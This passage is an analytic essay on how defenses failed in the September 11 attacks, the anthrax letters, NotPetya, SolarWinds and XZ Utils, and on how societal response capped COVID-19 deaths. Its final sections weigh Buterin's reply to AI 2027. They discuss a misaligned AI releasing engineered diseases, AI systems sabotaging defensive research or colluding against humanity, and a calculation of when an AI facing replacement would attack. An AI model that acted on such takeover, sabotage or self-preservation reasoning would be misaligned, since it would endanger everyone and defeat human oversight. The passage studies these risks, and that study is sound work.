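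The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but the toll could have been much higher. Between 16,400 and 18,800 civilians were in the World Trade Center complex when the first plane hit, and at least 87% of them survived. Of the dead whose workplaces the commission could identify, only about 5% worked below the floors the planes struck. After a bombing in 1993, the building's owner had improved the stairwells and trained staff and tenants. Evacuation took more than four hours in 1993, but in 2001 most people who could use the stairs got out in less than an hour. Passengers on the fourth plane fought the hijackers, and it crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. AVweb's *Operational Mayhem* reports the commission's view that the plane would otherwise have reached the White House or the Capitol.

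### The anthrax letters

The record of defense against biological terrorism looked even better in 2001. By Bleek's count, Aum Shinrikyo was the only non-state group that had tried an airborne biological attack. It failed, but the authorities deserved little credit because they hadn't noticed the attack.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two American senators and several media organizations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), 22 people fell ill. Eleven had inhaled the spores, and five of those eleven died. Four of the dead had no connection with the addressees. They were two workers at a Washington post office, a New York hospital worker, and a 94-year-old Connecticut woman who probably received contaminated mail.

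The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's main laboratory for defense against infectious diseases. Geneticists traced the spores to a flask that Ivins had made and maintained. Locks and containment rooms can keep outsiders away from dangerous bacteria, but Ivins needed access to do his job. The FBI suggested that he acted because his life's work seemed headed for failure unless something unexpected happened.

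No court tested this account, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him (*FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation*, Harvard National Security Journal, 2010). The FBI had earlier suspected another scientist from the same laboratory, Steven Hatfill, who turned out never to have had access to the rooms where the flask was kept. The investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 hours of work. In the early years, investigators couldn't tell whether a state, a terrorist group or one person was responsible. A state that secretly carried out a similar attack might therefore have little reason to fear quick retaliation.

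Besides killing people, the letters contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. One mail-sorting center stayed closed for 26 months and another for almost three and a half years. Cleaning the buildings on Capitol Hill cost $27 million.

Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, which limited the harm far more than anything the defenders did. The first letters were postmarked September 18, but doctors didn't identify the first case until early October, and investigators didn't recover a letter until October 12, after the second batch had been mailed. A contagious disease could have gone through several generations of infection in those weeks. The sender may also have wanted to frighten people more than to kill them, since the letters either named anthrax or told readers to take penicillin, though postal workers handling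 the sealed envelopes couldn't see these warnings.

### NotPetya

In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch in March, and the risk-modeling firm RMS estimated that it protected about 85% of people using Windows 8, according to Insurance Times. RMS put the damage at $0.5 billion and thought it would have been $3–6 billion if the worm had struck two months earlier. Johansmeyer estimates that the actual damage was about ten times RMS's figure, but the patch could have prevented most of the harm under either estimate.

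NotPetya arrived the following month. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had broken into the servers of a small Ukrainian software company and hidden the program in its products, including the accounting software MeDoc. People normally protect themselves by installing updates and avoiding files from strangers, but this attack came in an update from a company its users had good reason to trust. The program then spread to other computers, partly by using a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.

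NotPetya looked like ransomware and displayed a $300 ransom demand, but RMS found no evidence that paying restored any data. Companies that were ready to bargain with the attackers could not, just as flight crews could not bargain with the September 11 hijackers in 2001.

NotPetya did some of its worst damage to the shipping company Maersk, which did business in Ukraine. Maersk's staff had recent backups of almost every server except the domain controllers, the machines that map a network and decide who may use which parts of it. They lacked those backups because Maersk had about 150 domain controllers that constantly copied data to one another, so any of them could replace any other, according to *Sobering Account of the NotPetya Cyberattack* (2018), which quotes a longer article in *Wired*. This was excellent protection against machines breaking independently. Even if each controller had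 had only a 50% chance of surviving, the chance of losing at least 149 of them would have been practically zero. But NotPetya could reach them all through the same network, and the staff found only one intact copy, in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it just before the attack, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*.

Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that its chairman said would normally take six months. He said shipping volume fell only 20% during that time, CIO Dive reports. Staff went back to pen and paper, but 17 port terminals were still shut down or otherwise disrupted, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*.

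Maersk's annual report, quoted in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*, puts the loss from the attack at $250–300 million, while RMS estimated $450 million. According to FreightWaves, Maersk's main shipping business still made an underlying profit of $511 million that year, after a loss the year before.

RMS estimated the total damage at $2.5–3 billion, and the US government estimated it at $10 billion. The lower estimate is hard to believe, because Johansmeyer's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, gives losses for Merck, FedEx and Maersk alone that add up to about $3.3 billion. *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts the loss in Ukraine, the intended target, at about $560 million, or half a percent of the country's economy. If the $10 billion figure is right, more than 90% of the damage happened elsewhere,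 some of it in Russia. The limited reach of the Ukrainian software probably reduced the damage, since RMS found that three-quarters of the attack was concentrated in Ukraine. A worm that started in software used all over the world could have entered many more companies.

### SolarWinds

One such program was Orion, which the American company SolarWinds sold for managing computer networks. About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded contaminated updates to it. As with MeDoc, the customers were following security experts' advice to install updates, which is usually safe. Incidents that reach companies through their software make up only 2% of the insurance claims in Verizon's study.

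American officials described the attackers as probably Russian. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers had been inside its systems for at least nine months before they tested their method in October 2019. The contaminated versions came out between March and June 2020. The attackers inserted their code during the build, the automated process that turns source code into a finished product, so customers received a genuine SolarWinds update that also contained the attackers' code. The stored source code, which programmers might have checked, was unchanged.

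The security company FireEye first revealed the attack in December 2020, after the attackers had had access to SolarWinds for nearly two years. White House official Anne Neuberger told reporters that American intelligence agencies missed it because they largely can't see into private networks and the attackers operated from inside the United States. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reports that the attackers had full access to files and email at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

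SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 of the 18,000 customers were hacked. The company had reason to prefer a low number, but the government's count is similar. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on servers with no internet connection, where the attackers couldn't send instructions. The attackers chose only a few of the rest.

American agencies called the operation "an intelligence gathering effort", according to TechTarget, and a spy who breaks into thousands of networks is more likely to get caught. Johansmeyer puts the economic cost at less than $200 million, though this leaves out the value of the stolen secrets. Neuberger said that the potential access "far exceeded the number of known compromises", as HSToday reports. The defenses had failed to keep the attackers out of these networks, and the damage stayed low mostly because the attackers were after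 intelligence. Attackers who sent a destructive program through the same update would not have needed to select a few targets. If the program could run without further instructions, it could also have damaged servers cut off from the internet.

### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free data compression program found on almost every computer that runs the Linux operating system, including many of the servers behind the internet. Nearly 30,000 software packages in two popular versions of Linux used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils for years.

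Late in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful improvements. According to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025), Collin then came under sustained pressure, and Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with the right to change the code and, by early 2024, also controlled the project's website. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, but *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) identifies only eight malicious changes to XZ Utils, so the record would have looked excellent to anyone judging it by the share of good work.

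Anyone can read an open-source project's code, so these projects rely on the chance that somebody will notice bad code. Jia Tan hid parts of the backdoor in files that looked like test data. Another part appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public code, so even a careful reader might have missed it. The backdoor could have let the attacker run any command on an affected computer with full control. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that security experts gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

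The first contaminated version came out on February 24, 2024. In the following weeks, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to his test machines used a surprising amount of computing power, and that a tool for finding programming mistakes was reporting errors. The login delay was about half a second (Mastronardi, 2026, *Half a Second*). He investigated and published a warning on March 29, which was 34 days after the release. His machines ran the development version of Debian, a kind of Linux, which gets new software well before the stable version does. He recalls that he first suspected only Debian's version of XZ Utils, then found that the original project was contaminated (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). The backdoor had also reached a release of Fedora, another kind of Linux. Nobody has identified Jia Tan.

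### Comparing the causes

| Case | Record beforehand | What defenders had planned for | Damage | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | No terrorist hijacking of a US airliner since 1986 | Bombs, and hijackers who bargain | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Evacuation, and the passengers of the fourth plane |
| Anthrax letters | One known group had tried an airborne attack, with no apparent victims | Outsiders trying to get hold of bacteria | 5 deaths and 17 other illnesses | A disease that rarely spreads between people, and antibiotics |
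| NotPetya | A patch protected about 85% of Windows 8 users from WannaCry | Files from strangers, and criminals who want money | $2.5–10 billion | Software used mainly in one country, surviving backups and luck |
| SolarWinds | Incidents involving software suppliers were 2% of claims | Tampering with the source code | Stolen data from nine agencies and about 100 companies | The attackers' interest in spying |
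| XZ Utils | Only eight known malicious changes from a contributor with over 500 patches | Mistakes and bad code that a reader could notice | None known | One engineer's curiosity |

The numbers in the second column measure very different things, and none is a proper success rate for the defense that failed. The records for September 11 and the anthrax letters also reflect how few people had tried such attacks.

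Four possible causes come up repeatedly, though none of them applies clearly to all five cases.

| Case | Trusted channel | Common-mode failure | Goal that defenders hadn't planned for | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 | No | Yes, through a shared assumption | Yes | No |
| Anthrax letters | Yes, the mail | No | Unclear | Yes, according to the FBI |
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
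| SolarWinds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| XZ Utils | Yes | Potentially | Unknown | An outsider who became one |

These attacks most often got through by a trusted channel, such as mail or software updates. People let these items through because checking each one thoroughly would cost too much and almost all of them are harmless. At a meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants distinguished between commercial software, where users have to trust the company, and open-source software, where they trust the code and the process behind it. Attackers abused both kinds of trust. However, three of the four cases with a trusted channel involve software, so the pattern may apply more to software than to attacks in general.

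September 11 doesn't fit the pattern of abusing a trusted channel, since the hijackers went through checkpoints where screeners were supposed to look for weapons. If having a ticket counted as being trusted, almost any attack would fit. The anthrax letters contaminated many buildings, but they weren't a common-mode failure because no single flaw defeated several defenses at once. SolarWinds doesn't fit the pattern of an unexpected goal, because every government expects foreign spies. The popular explanation that defenders failed to imagine what attackers wanted is only partly convincing for NotPetya. It is convincing for September 11, though even then the FAA had imagined suicide hijackings and thought them unlikely.

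Insiders seem rarer. One case allegedly involved an insider, and in another the attacker spent about two years becoming one. In NotPetya and SolarWinds, outsiders got similar access by breaking into a supplier. A company that screens its own employees carefully is still exposed to its suppliers' weaknesses.

### The trouble with choosing failures

These five cases are famous because a defense failed or nearly did, so they prove that certain mechanisms exist but not how often they operate. Four of the five involved a trusted channel, but we can't tell whether that is unusual without data that include ordinary attacks. Verizon's claims data are better evidence on this point. Incidents involving software suppliers were rare in those data, but their largest losses were far larger than those from other incidents. This supports the idea that trusted channels matter more for the tail than for the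 typical case, although few claims are that large.

Attackers evidently abuse trusted channels quite often, but few of these attacks become disasters on the scale of NotPetya. A list of only famous cases would make such attacks look rarer and more destructive than they are. Several less famous ones occurred in 2026. *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref* (McCarthy and Read, 2026) describes how attackers added malicious code to three packages for the programming language Rust. One of the packages was present in three-quarters of the computing environments with Rust that the security company Wiz had examined. Rust's security team deleted the malicious versions the same day. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers repeatedly tampered with a backup program, for short periods each time.

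People can count only the near misses they notice, so finding the backdoor in XZ Utils doesn't show how many similar ones exist. If defenders find 90% of such backdoors, one discovery suggests a total of about one. If they find only 10%, one discovery suggests about ten, nine of which are still in place.

The evidence fits two explanations for the discovery. One is luck, since Freund noticed side effects that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Jia Tan seems to have tried to avoid them. *Wolves in the Repository* records that the backdoor was causing errors by March 4, and that altered files and a new version followed within days. The more optimistic explanation is that many people run and test a program this widely used, so somebody was likely to notice something odd before long. Freund's discovery took five weeks, and anyone else who measured login times would have seen the same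 delay.

Secrecy also hides defenders' successes, as it does with foiled terrorist plots, which makes defense look worse than it is. Undiscovered backdoors have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Famous cases can distort judgment in another way. Johansmeyer complains that writers have treated NotPetya as the standard example of a cyber catastrophe since the US government called it the most destructive cyberattack in history, although it cost less than the average event on his list. He argues that the resulting fear makes commanders too reluctant to use cyberattacks. The cost of past attacks isn't enough evidence for that conclusion, but his warning about vivid stories is a good one. The story of the server in Ghana is easy to remember, while hardly anyone writes about the companies that NotPetya reached but barely affected.

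### How far these attacks were from ruin

An optimist can find the same five cases encouraging. The attacks were all far worse than typical ones, but none came close to destroying a society, and defenders strengthened their defenses after each one. September 11 killed about 1 in 100,000 Americans, and the anthrax letters killed five people. NotPetya cost Ukraine half a percent of a year's output. According to Johansmeyer, the stock market didn't react to NotPetya, and the combined damage from NotPetya and WannaCry was about a fifth of that from Hurricane Ida in 2021.

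The later software attacks are a reason for caution about those improvements. One remedy is provenance, a record that lets users check where and how a package was built. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes a malicious package with a valid provenance record. The worm used the package to steal passwords and other credentials and to publish more copies of itself.

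Much of what limited the damage was outside the defenders' control, including a disease that rarely spreads between people, an attacker who wanted secrets, and a power cut in Ghana. But preparation also saved lives at the World Trade Center, and Maersk recovered partly because it had backed up most of its servers. These cases don't show whether luck or preparation usually matters more.

Selection also partly explains why none of the cases ended in ruin, as it does in Tabarrok's data. But it can't explain why the five cases include no attack more severe than September 11 and less severe than the end of civilization. People would have recorded a terrorist attack that killed 100,000 people, or a cyberattack that shut down a continent for a month, and neither has happened.

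## Whether society's response cuts off the worst outcomes

One optimistic explanation for why no attack has been worse than September 11 is that people react while damage is mounting. They stay at home, patch software, repair power lines and fight back. If the reaction grows with the damage, it could cap the damage from even the largest attacks, however bad the original defenses were. In the 1,000-attack model, such a cap barely changed expected deaths, but it ruled out a catastrophe for as long as it held. The best evidence on whether real caps hold comes from COVID-19, because billions of people reacted to it for years and researchers recorded much of what they did.

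### A model of an epidemic that people react to

Let $R_0$ be the number of people each case would infect if everyone were susceptible and nobody changed their behavior, and let $S$ be the share of people who are still susceptible. Now suppose that people cut back on contacts as daily deaths $D$ rise, and that this multiplies transmission by $e^{-kD}$. The number $k$ measures how strongly they react. Each case then infects

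$$R = R_0\,S\,e^{-kD}$$

other people. When $R$ is above 1, infections rise, deaths follow, and people become more careful. When it is below 1, deaths fall and people relax. The balance lies at $R = 1$, which gives

$$D = \frac{\ln(R_0 S)}{k}$$

If a disease has an $R_0$ of 3 and each additional daily death per million cuts transmission by 26% ($k = 0.3$), deaths level off at 3.7 per million a day, or about 1,200 a day in a country of 332 million, about the population of the United States. Engineering the disease to be twice as contagious would raise that level by only 63%. Making it ten times as deadly wouldn't change the level, because the formula doesn't include the share of patients who die. The same 1,200 deaths a day would come from a tenth as many infections.

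The formula limits daily deaths but not the total. Without a vaccine, infections continue until only a third of the population is still susceptible. If 1% of infected people die and survivors stay immune, 2.2 million people die in total. If people did not react, the epidemic would overshoot that point, infect 94% of the population and kill 3.1 million. If people react twice as strongly, daily deaths halve but continue for about twice as long, so the total is still 2.2 million. For the disease that is ten times as deadly, the total would be 22 million, spread over many decades.

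Two months into the pandemic, the economist John Cochrane simulated a model of this kind in *An SIR model with behavior* (2020). $R$ drifted toward 1 however strongly people reacted. A stronger reaction lowered the curve without changing its shape, and the epidemic went "on and on and on".

Society's response can therefore gain years, but whether it saves many lives depends on what people do with the time. *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19* (Atkeson and Kissler, 2024) estimated how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by February 2024 under three scenarios.

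| Scenario | Deaths |
|---|---|
| People change their behavior and get vaccines | 1.18 million |
| People change their behavior but have no vaccines | 1.98 million |
| People get vaccines but never change their behavior | 3.35 million |

The first two rows differ by about 800,000 lives, the estimate Atkeson and Kissler prefer. They warn against using the third row as a benchmark, because more than 60,000 people a day would die at its peak and it is hard to believe that nobody would react. The row mainly shows that vaccines alone would have come too late. Changes in behavior alone would have postponed infections, but nearly everyone would have caught the disease eventually. Because of the delay, about two-thirds of Americans received a vaccine before their first infection. This surprised experts, since a well-known 2006 study of pandemic influenza had concluded that vaccination would do almost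 nothing if it started more than 120 days after the first case.

### What people did during COVID-19

The prediction that daily deaths level off held up well during COVID-19. Atkeson, Kopecky and Zha (2021), in *Behavior and the Transmission of COVID-19*, found that after the first surge, the growth rate of daily deaths stayed fairly close to zero for months in 69 countries and 34 American states. In the United States, total deaths rose roughly linearly almost from the start, whereas standard models predict that daily deaths grow explosively and then collapse.

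The details fit less well. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, divided transmission by $1 + (D/D_c)^n$ instead of using an exponential, where $D_c$ is the number of daily deaths that halves transmission and $n$ sets how sharply people react. Deaths then level off at

$$D = D_c\,(R_0 - 1)^{1/n}$$

With an $R_0$ of 3, $n = 2$ and $D_c$ at 50 deaths a day among 10 million people, the level is 71 deaths a day. If $n$ is 1, doubling $R_0$ from 3 to 6 makes the level 2.5 times as high, compared with 1.6 times under the exponential. So how much a more contagious disease raises daily deaths depends partly on the shape of the response curve, which nobody has measured at the extreme.

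Weitz and colleagues then compared deaths with phone data on people's movements in 17 American states. In their basic model, people become more cautious until deaths peak, but in most of the states people were already moving around more before the peak. Two additions to the model could explain this. People may have tired of staying at home, and they may also have made lasting changes, such as wearing masks, that made each contact safer. Atkeson and Kissler also had to include fatigue to match the later waves. In their model, $k$ falls to 35% of its initial value in November 2020, which by the formula above nearly triples the level at which deaths settle.

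It matters whether people act on their own or because governments order them to, since a catastrophe might leave no government able to give orders. Studies from the first weeks of the pandemic disagree about how much voluntary changes achieved. According to a review in Zozmann, Schüler and colleagues (2024), *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic*, one study estimated that voluntary changes reduced deaths by 9% and mandates by 14%. Another concluded that voluntary changes could not have brought $R$ below 1. "Voluntary" in these studies usually meant only that there was no stay-at-home order yet. Governments were already issuing warnings and advice, which probably affected people's choices.

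Dutch data cover a much longer period. Bussemakers, Giardina and de Bruin (2026), in *Disentangling enforced and voluntary behaviour change during the COVID-19 Pandemic, the Netherlands*, tracked seven kinds of behavior between 2020 and 2023, using phone data and more than a million survey responses. When hospital admissions rose, people became more careful in all of these behaviors except handwashing. This reaction didn't consistently weaken over time. The effects of advice and mandates varied. Closing shops, restaurants and theaters greatly reduced visits to them, but other restrictions did little, and some were associated with less caution. Studies that ignore voluntary changes tend to overestimate the effects of government measures. For example, accounting for hospital admissions reduced the apparent effect of advice to get tested by between a third and 100%.

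This is encouraging because it suggests that part of the cap doesn't depend on enforcement. But the Netherlands is rich and well organized. *Evaluating the effects of population mobility on transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Trauer, Shipman and colleagues, 2026) studied 122 countries and found that people's movements closely tracked transmission in much of Western Europe and North America. In 47 countries, many of them poorer, a model that left out movement did best. Staying at home may reduce transmission less where homes are crowded, or phone data may describe poorer populations badly.

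### Damage done before anyone reacts

People can't react to something they haven't noticed. Until they do, infections grow by a factor of

$$2^{\,\text{delay}/\text{doubling time}}$$

| Delay before anyone reacts | Growth if cases double every 3 days | Growth if cases double every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 times | 3 times |
| 20 days | 100 times | 7 times |
| 30 days | 1,000 times | 20 times |
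| 60 days | 1 million times | 380 times |

If an attacker secretly infected 1,000 people at airports and cases doubled every 3 days, about a million people would be infected after 30 days. If the disease killed half of its victims and society did not respond until then, about 500,000 people would die even if the response stopped all further spread. Noticing the outbreak 3 days sooner would halve that number.

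Deaths are a particularly late signal. If a disease kills 1% of those it infects, three weeks after infection, and cases double every 3 days, one death implies about 100 infections three weeks ago, which have become 12,800 by now. In Cochrane's simulations, infections reached a smooth plateau when people reacted to the number of infections. When people reacted to deaths, they let the epidemic get out of control, overreacted and then relaxed too early, which produced a series of shrinking waves. Weitz and colleagues found that the swings grew as the gap between infection and death lengthened from 7 to 28 days. Cochrane recommended random testing so that people could see how many of their neighbors had the virus.

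People may not react early even to a visible threat. Atkeson and Kissler blame New York City's severe first wave largely on a late response, although Italy had been through the same thing a few weeks earlier. The rest of the United States then reacted much more strongly to New York than it had to Italy. People seem to learn from disasters close to home, but if an attacker released a disease in twenty cities on the same day, none of those cities could learn from an earlier outbreak in another.

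### Reversing the damage from cyberattacks

Computer worms can spread far faster than any disease. In January 2003, the number of machines infected with the Slammer worm initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, too fast for any human response to limit it. Cleanup was fairly easy because Slammer carried no code to destroy data. The main reason for optimism about cyberattacks is that it may be possible to undo the harm afterward.

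In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, the insurance researcher Tom Johansmeyer (2024) argues that what matters in a disaster is reversibility, or how easily the damage can be repaired, not how far it spreads. WannaCry infected computers in around 150 countries and cost $4 billion. Hurricane Ian mostly hit Florida and the Carolinas but cost about $100 billion, because people had to physically rebuild what it damaged. In a later interview, *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (2025), he adds that cyber losses should grow as more business depends on computers, but that reversibility will still constrain them.

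The response to WannaCry limited the damage, but partly by luck. On the day the worm appeared, May 12, 2017, the British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that its code contained the address of a website that didn't exist, and registered the address for about $10. He didn't yet know that the worm checked for that site before attacking a machine and stopped if it got an answer. This kill switch stopped most new infections within hours, though it did nothing for files that were already locked. It worked only because the attackers had included the check, which they could have left out.

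Defenders can patch again after each attack, but the response to WannaCry protected them less than optimists might expect. Microsoft extended its March patch to versions of Windows that it no longer supported. Six weeks later, NotPetya still spread to unpatched machines through the same flaw, and it could also use stolen passwords to reach patched ones.

Some insurers have said that both worms would have been much worse if no patch had existed. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, replies that they could also have been much milder, and that alarmists rarely mention this. This is true, but the milder possibility doesn't offset the worse one. If a $4 billion worm could just as easily have cost $400 million or $40 billion, the average of those two alternatives is about $20 billion, five times the actual cost.

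### Evidence from blackouts

*Lights Out* tests reversibility on the attack people fear most, one that cuts off electricity. In 2015, Russian hackers blacked out parts of Ukraine, affecting 230,000 people for one to six hours. In 2003, an accidental blackout affected 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada for at least 29 hours, cost less than $10 billion and caused no unrest. In 2021, Hurricane Ida destroyed over 22,000 power poles and 5,261 transformers and left at least 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, again without unrest. New York's 1977 blackout lasted only 25 hours, but looting and rioting may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. Johansmeyer attributes the difference to existing grievances, not to the length of the outage.

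These cases are good evidence that societies can cope with losing power for a day, or for a week in one region, but much weaker evidence that they could cope with an attack designed to cause a lasting outage. Ukrainian crews restored power in 2015 largely by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand, which a more automated grid might not allow. In April 2022, attackers tried to cut power to 2 million Ukrainians with software designed to hinder repairs. The attack failed, and Johansmeyer doubts that the outage would have lasted a week even if it had succeeded. He may be right, but the attempt shows that attackers can try to make outages harder to reverse.

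Irreversible damage would probably involve machines rather than data. In a 2007 American test called Aurora, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely switching its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. Large transformers can take a year or more to replace, and few countries keep many spares. An attack that destroyed dozens of them would resemble Hurricane Ida more than WannaCry, but it could hit every region at once. Deaths and the theft of secrets can't be reversed either. Ida contributed to more than 80 deaths, some from heat exhaustion while the power was out.

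Repair also depends on help from outside. In a simple example, 50 regions each have crews that would need 50 days to repair their own grid alone. If an attack hits one region and all the crews go there, the repair takes a day. If it hits all 50, no region has crews to lend, and the repairs take 50 days. Fifty times as many regions stay dark for 50 times as long, so the total outage is 2,500 times as large. Past blackouts can't show the effect of losing outside help, because in each of them most of the country or the continent still had power.

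### Flight 93 and cockpit doors

On September 11, people adapted in little more than an hour. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. United Flight 93 had left more than 25 minutes late, and the hijackers took it over at 9:28. Passengers and crew phoned their families, learned what had happened in New York and realized that cooperating would not save them. They attacked the hijackers at 9:57, and the plane crashed six minutes later, about 20 minutes from Washington by air.

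The passenger revolt on Flight 93 is close to the ideal case for adaptive response. The passengers got the information they needed, could act on it without anyone's permission, and refused to stay in their seats, as the whole plot had assumed they would. Their response came too late for the other three planes, which had all crashed by 9:37. If the four hijackings had happened within the same ten minutes, Flight 93 would probably have reached its target.

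Passengers kept fighting back after September 11. They helped overpower a man who tried to light a bomb in his shoe in December 2001 and another with a bomb in his underwear in 2009. American regulators also required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors by April 2003. Locked doors and passengers who fight back make it very hard to repeat September 11, although the lack of a repeat could also mean that few people have tried.

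Few people foresaw that reinforced cockpit doors, which keep hijackers out, could also help a pilot crash a plane deliberately. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked him out and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The doors were probably still worth installing, because a plane that hits a mountain kills far fewer people than one that hits a skyscraper. But society designs its responses to stop the last attack, and they can make a different one easier.

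### Buterin's case for passive defenses

Society would react too late to stop a fast or hidden attack, so some optimists prefer defenses that are already working when the attack begins. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this case in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI system called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading diseases in major cities in 2030, lets them infect almost everyone and then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours.

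Buterin objects that the scenario gives the attacker miraculous technology and leaves everyone else roughly where they are today. He suggests three layers of defense against airborne disease:

- Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light cut transmission by a factor of 4.
- Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, cut it by a factor of 3.
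- Treatments that strengthen the immune system in general cut it by a factor of 1.5.

Together they reduce transmission 18-fold, within Buterin's range of 10 to 20. He says a reduction in that range would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. The $R_0$ of measles is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so his claim holds near the top of the range but not at the bottom, where each measles case would still infect more than one other person.

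If $R$ does fall below 1, far fewer people are infected. At an $R$ of 0.8, the attacker who infected 1,000 people at airports would cause about 5,000 infections in total, even if nobody noticed the attack, instead of a million in the first month. Filters work before anyone has identified the disease, so they avoid the problem of delay.

But the benefit depends heavily on how widely people adopt these defenses. Suppose each layer covers only half of the occasions when the disease could spread. Better air then cuts transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4, isolation by 1.5 instead of 3, and stronger immunity by 1.2 instead of 1.5. Together they cut it by a factor of about 2.9 instead of 18. At 90% coverage, the combined factor is 11. A country that installs filters in its offices but not in its homes and buses gets much less than half of the benefit.

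Buterin predicts that the "endgame" in cybersecurity favors defense. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would do a lot of damage, but once everyone has one, developers can find all the bugs before release. This is the saturation that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, and it has the same weakness, since the last remaining flaw may be enough for a catastrophe. Buterin's main evidence is weak support for such a large claim, because it is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code from a survey that an AI system compiled. Perfect code also wouldn't have stopped the SolarWinds attackers, who put their own code into a genuine update.

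His last argument is that defenders can deter an attack without guaranteeing victory, because a good chance that the attack partly fails may be enough to discourage an AI system that already has a strong position. If the system values success at 100, failure at 0 and carrying on peacefully at 80, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 80%. But if it expects people to replace it soon, and so values carrying on peacefully at only 20, it should attack if its chance is above 20%. Deterrence works best on an attacker with something to lose, so it won't deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and may not deter a cornered AI.

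Buterin admits that many of these measures are unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world, and that his argument doesn't cover tiny drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognize). He also lists three preconditions: Consensus-1 must not control all of the world's local security forces, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or control what people read and hear so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

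### Who would control the defenses

The replies mostly dispute those preconditions. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a rival company with a friendly AI could foil any particular plan, including one that uses biological weapons. But he doubts that such a rival would exist. Companies may merge or go out of business, and he thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

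Abram Demski, another commenter, points out that in the scenario all the best defensive technology comes from AI systems in the same coalition. If one invention stood in the way of a takeover, those systems could fail to produce it or produce a bad version. Buterin's layers would then share a common-mode failure. Lukas Finnveden adds that several misaligned systems might cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, so having more companies doesn't guarantee independent defenders.

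Tom Davidson suggests that a worried company could check for sabotage by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own 50. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answers that the AI could pursue lots of impressive projects and neglect only the ones that mattered, and that people would never agree on whether this was sabotage or an honest difference in priorities. Finnveden replies that pressure from a whole company would be much harder to resist than complaints from a few employees, and Kokotajlo accepts the point. Davidson also doubts that six months matters so much, because both a takeover and the defenses against it would need years of physical construction.

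Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, questions whether people would build the defenses even if they could. He notes that COVID-19 didn't lead governments to end risky research on viruses, let alone invest heavily in fast defenses against the next pandemic. This is the most damaging reply to the general argument because it relies on what people have done and doesn't assume superhuman AI. Software may be an exception. When attackers tampered with three Rust packages in 2026, the language's security team removed them the same day, much faster than anyone could install air filters in a million buildings.

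Buterin's opponents are persuasive if one misaligned AI is far ahead of everyone else. Their objections are much weaker when the attackers are human terrorists using AI, who are unlikely to have the best models and can't secretly sabotage a government's air filters. Buterin's layers of biological defense are therefore more convincing against people than against the misaligned AI he wrote about. Deterrence, by contrast, is more convincing against an AI, which might care about its future, than against a suicidal cult, which does not. Kokotajlo himself agrees that a real conflict would be messier than his scenario and that more time would allow more defenses.

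### When response puts a cap on damage

Society's response limits damage when attacks are slow compared with the response, visible and repeated, and when they leave responders able to work. A city has time to act against a disease that doubles every week, but not against a computer worm that doubles every few seconds. Visibility depends partly on what the attacker wants. An extortionist has to announce an attack to get paid, whereas someone who wants destruction benefits from keeping it secret. Repetition gives people a chance to learn, as it did for the passengers on Flight 93, but it can't help if the first attack is ruinous.

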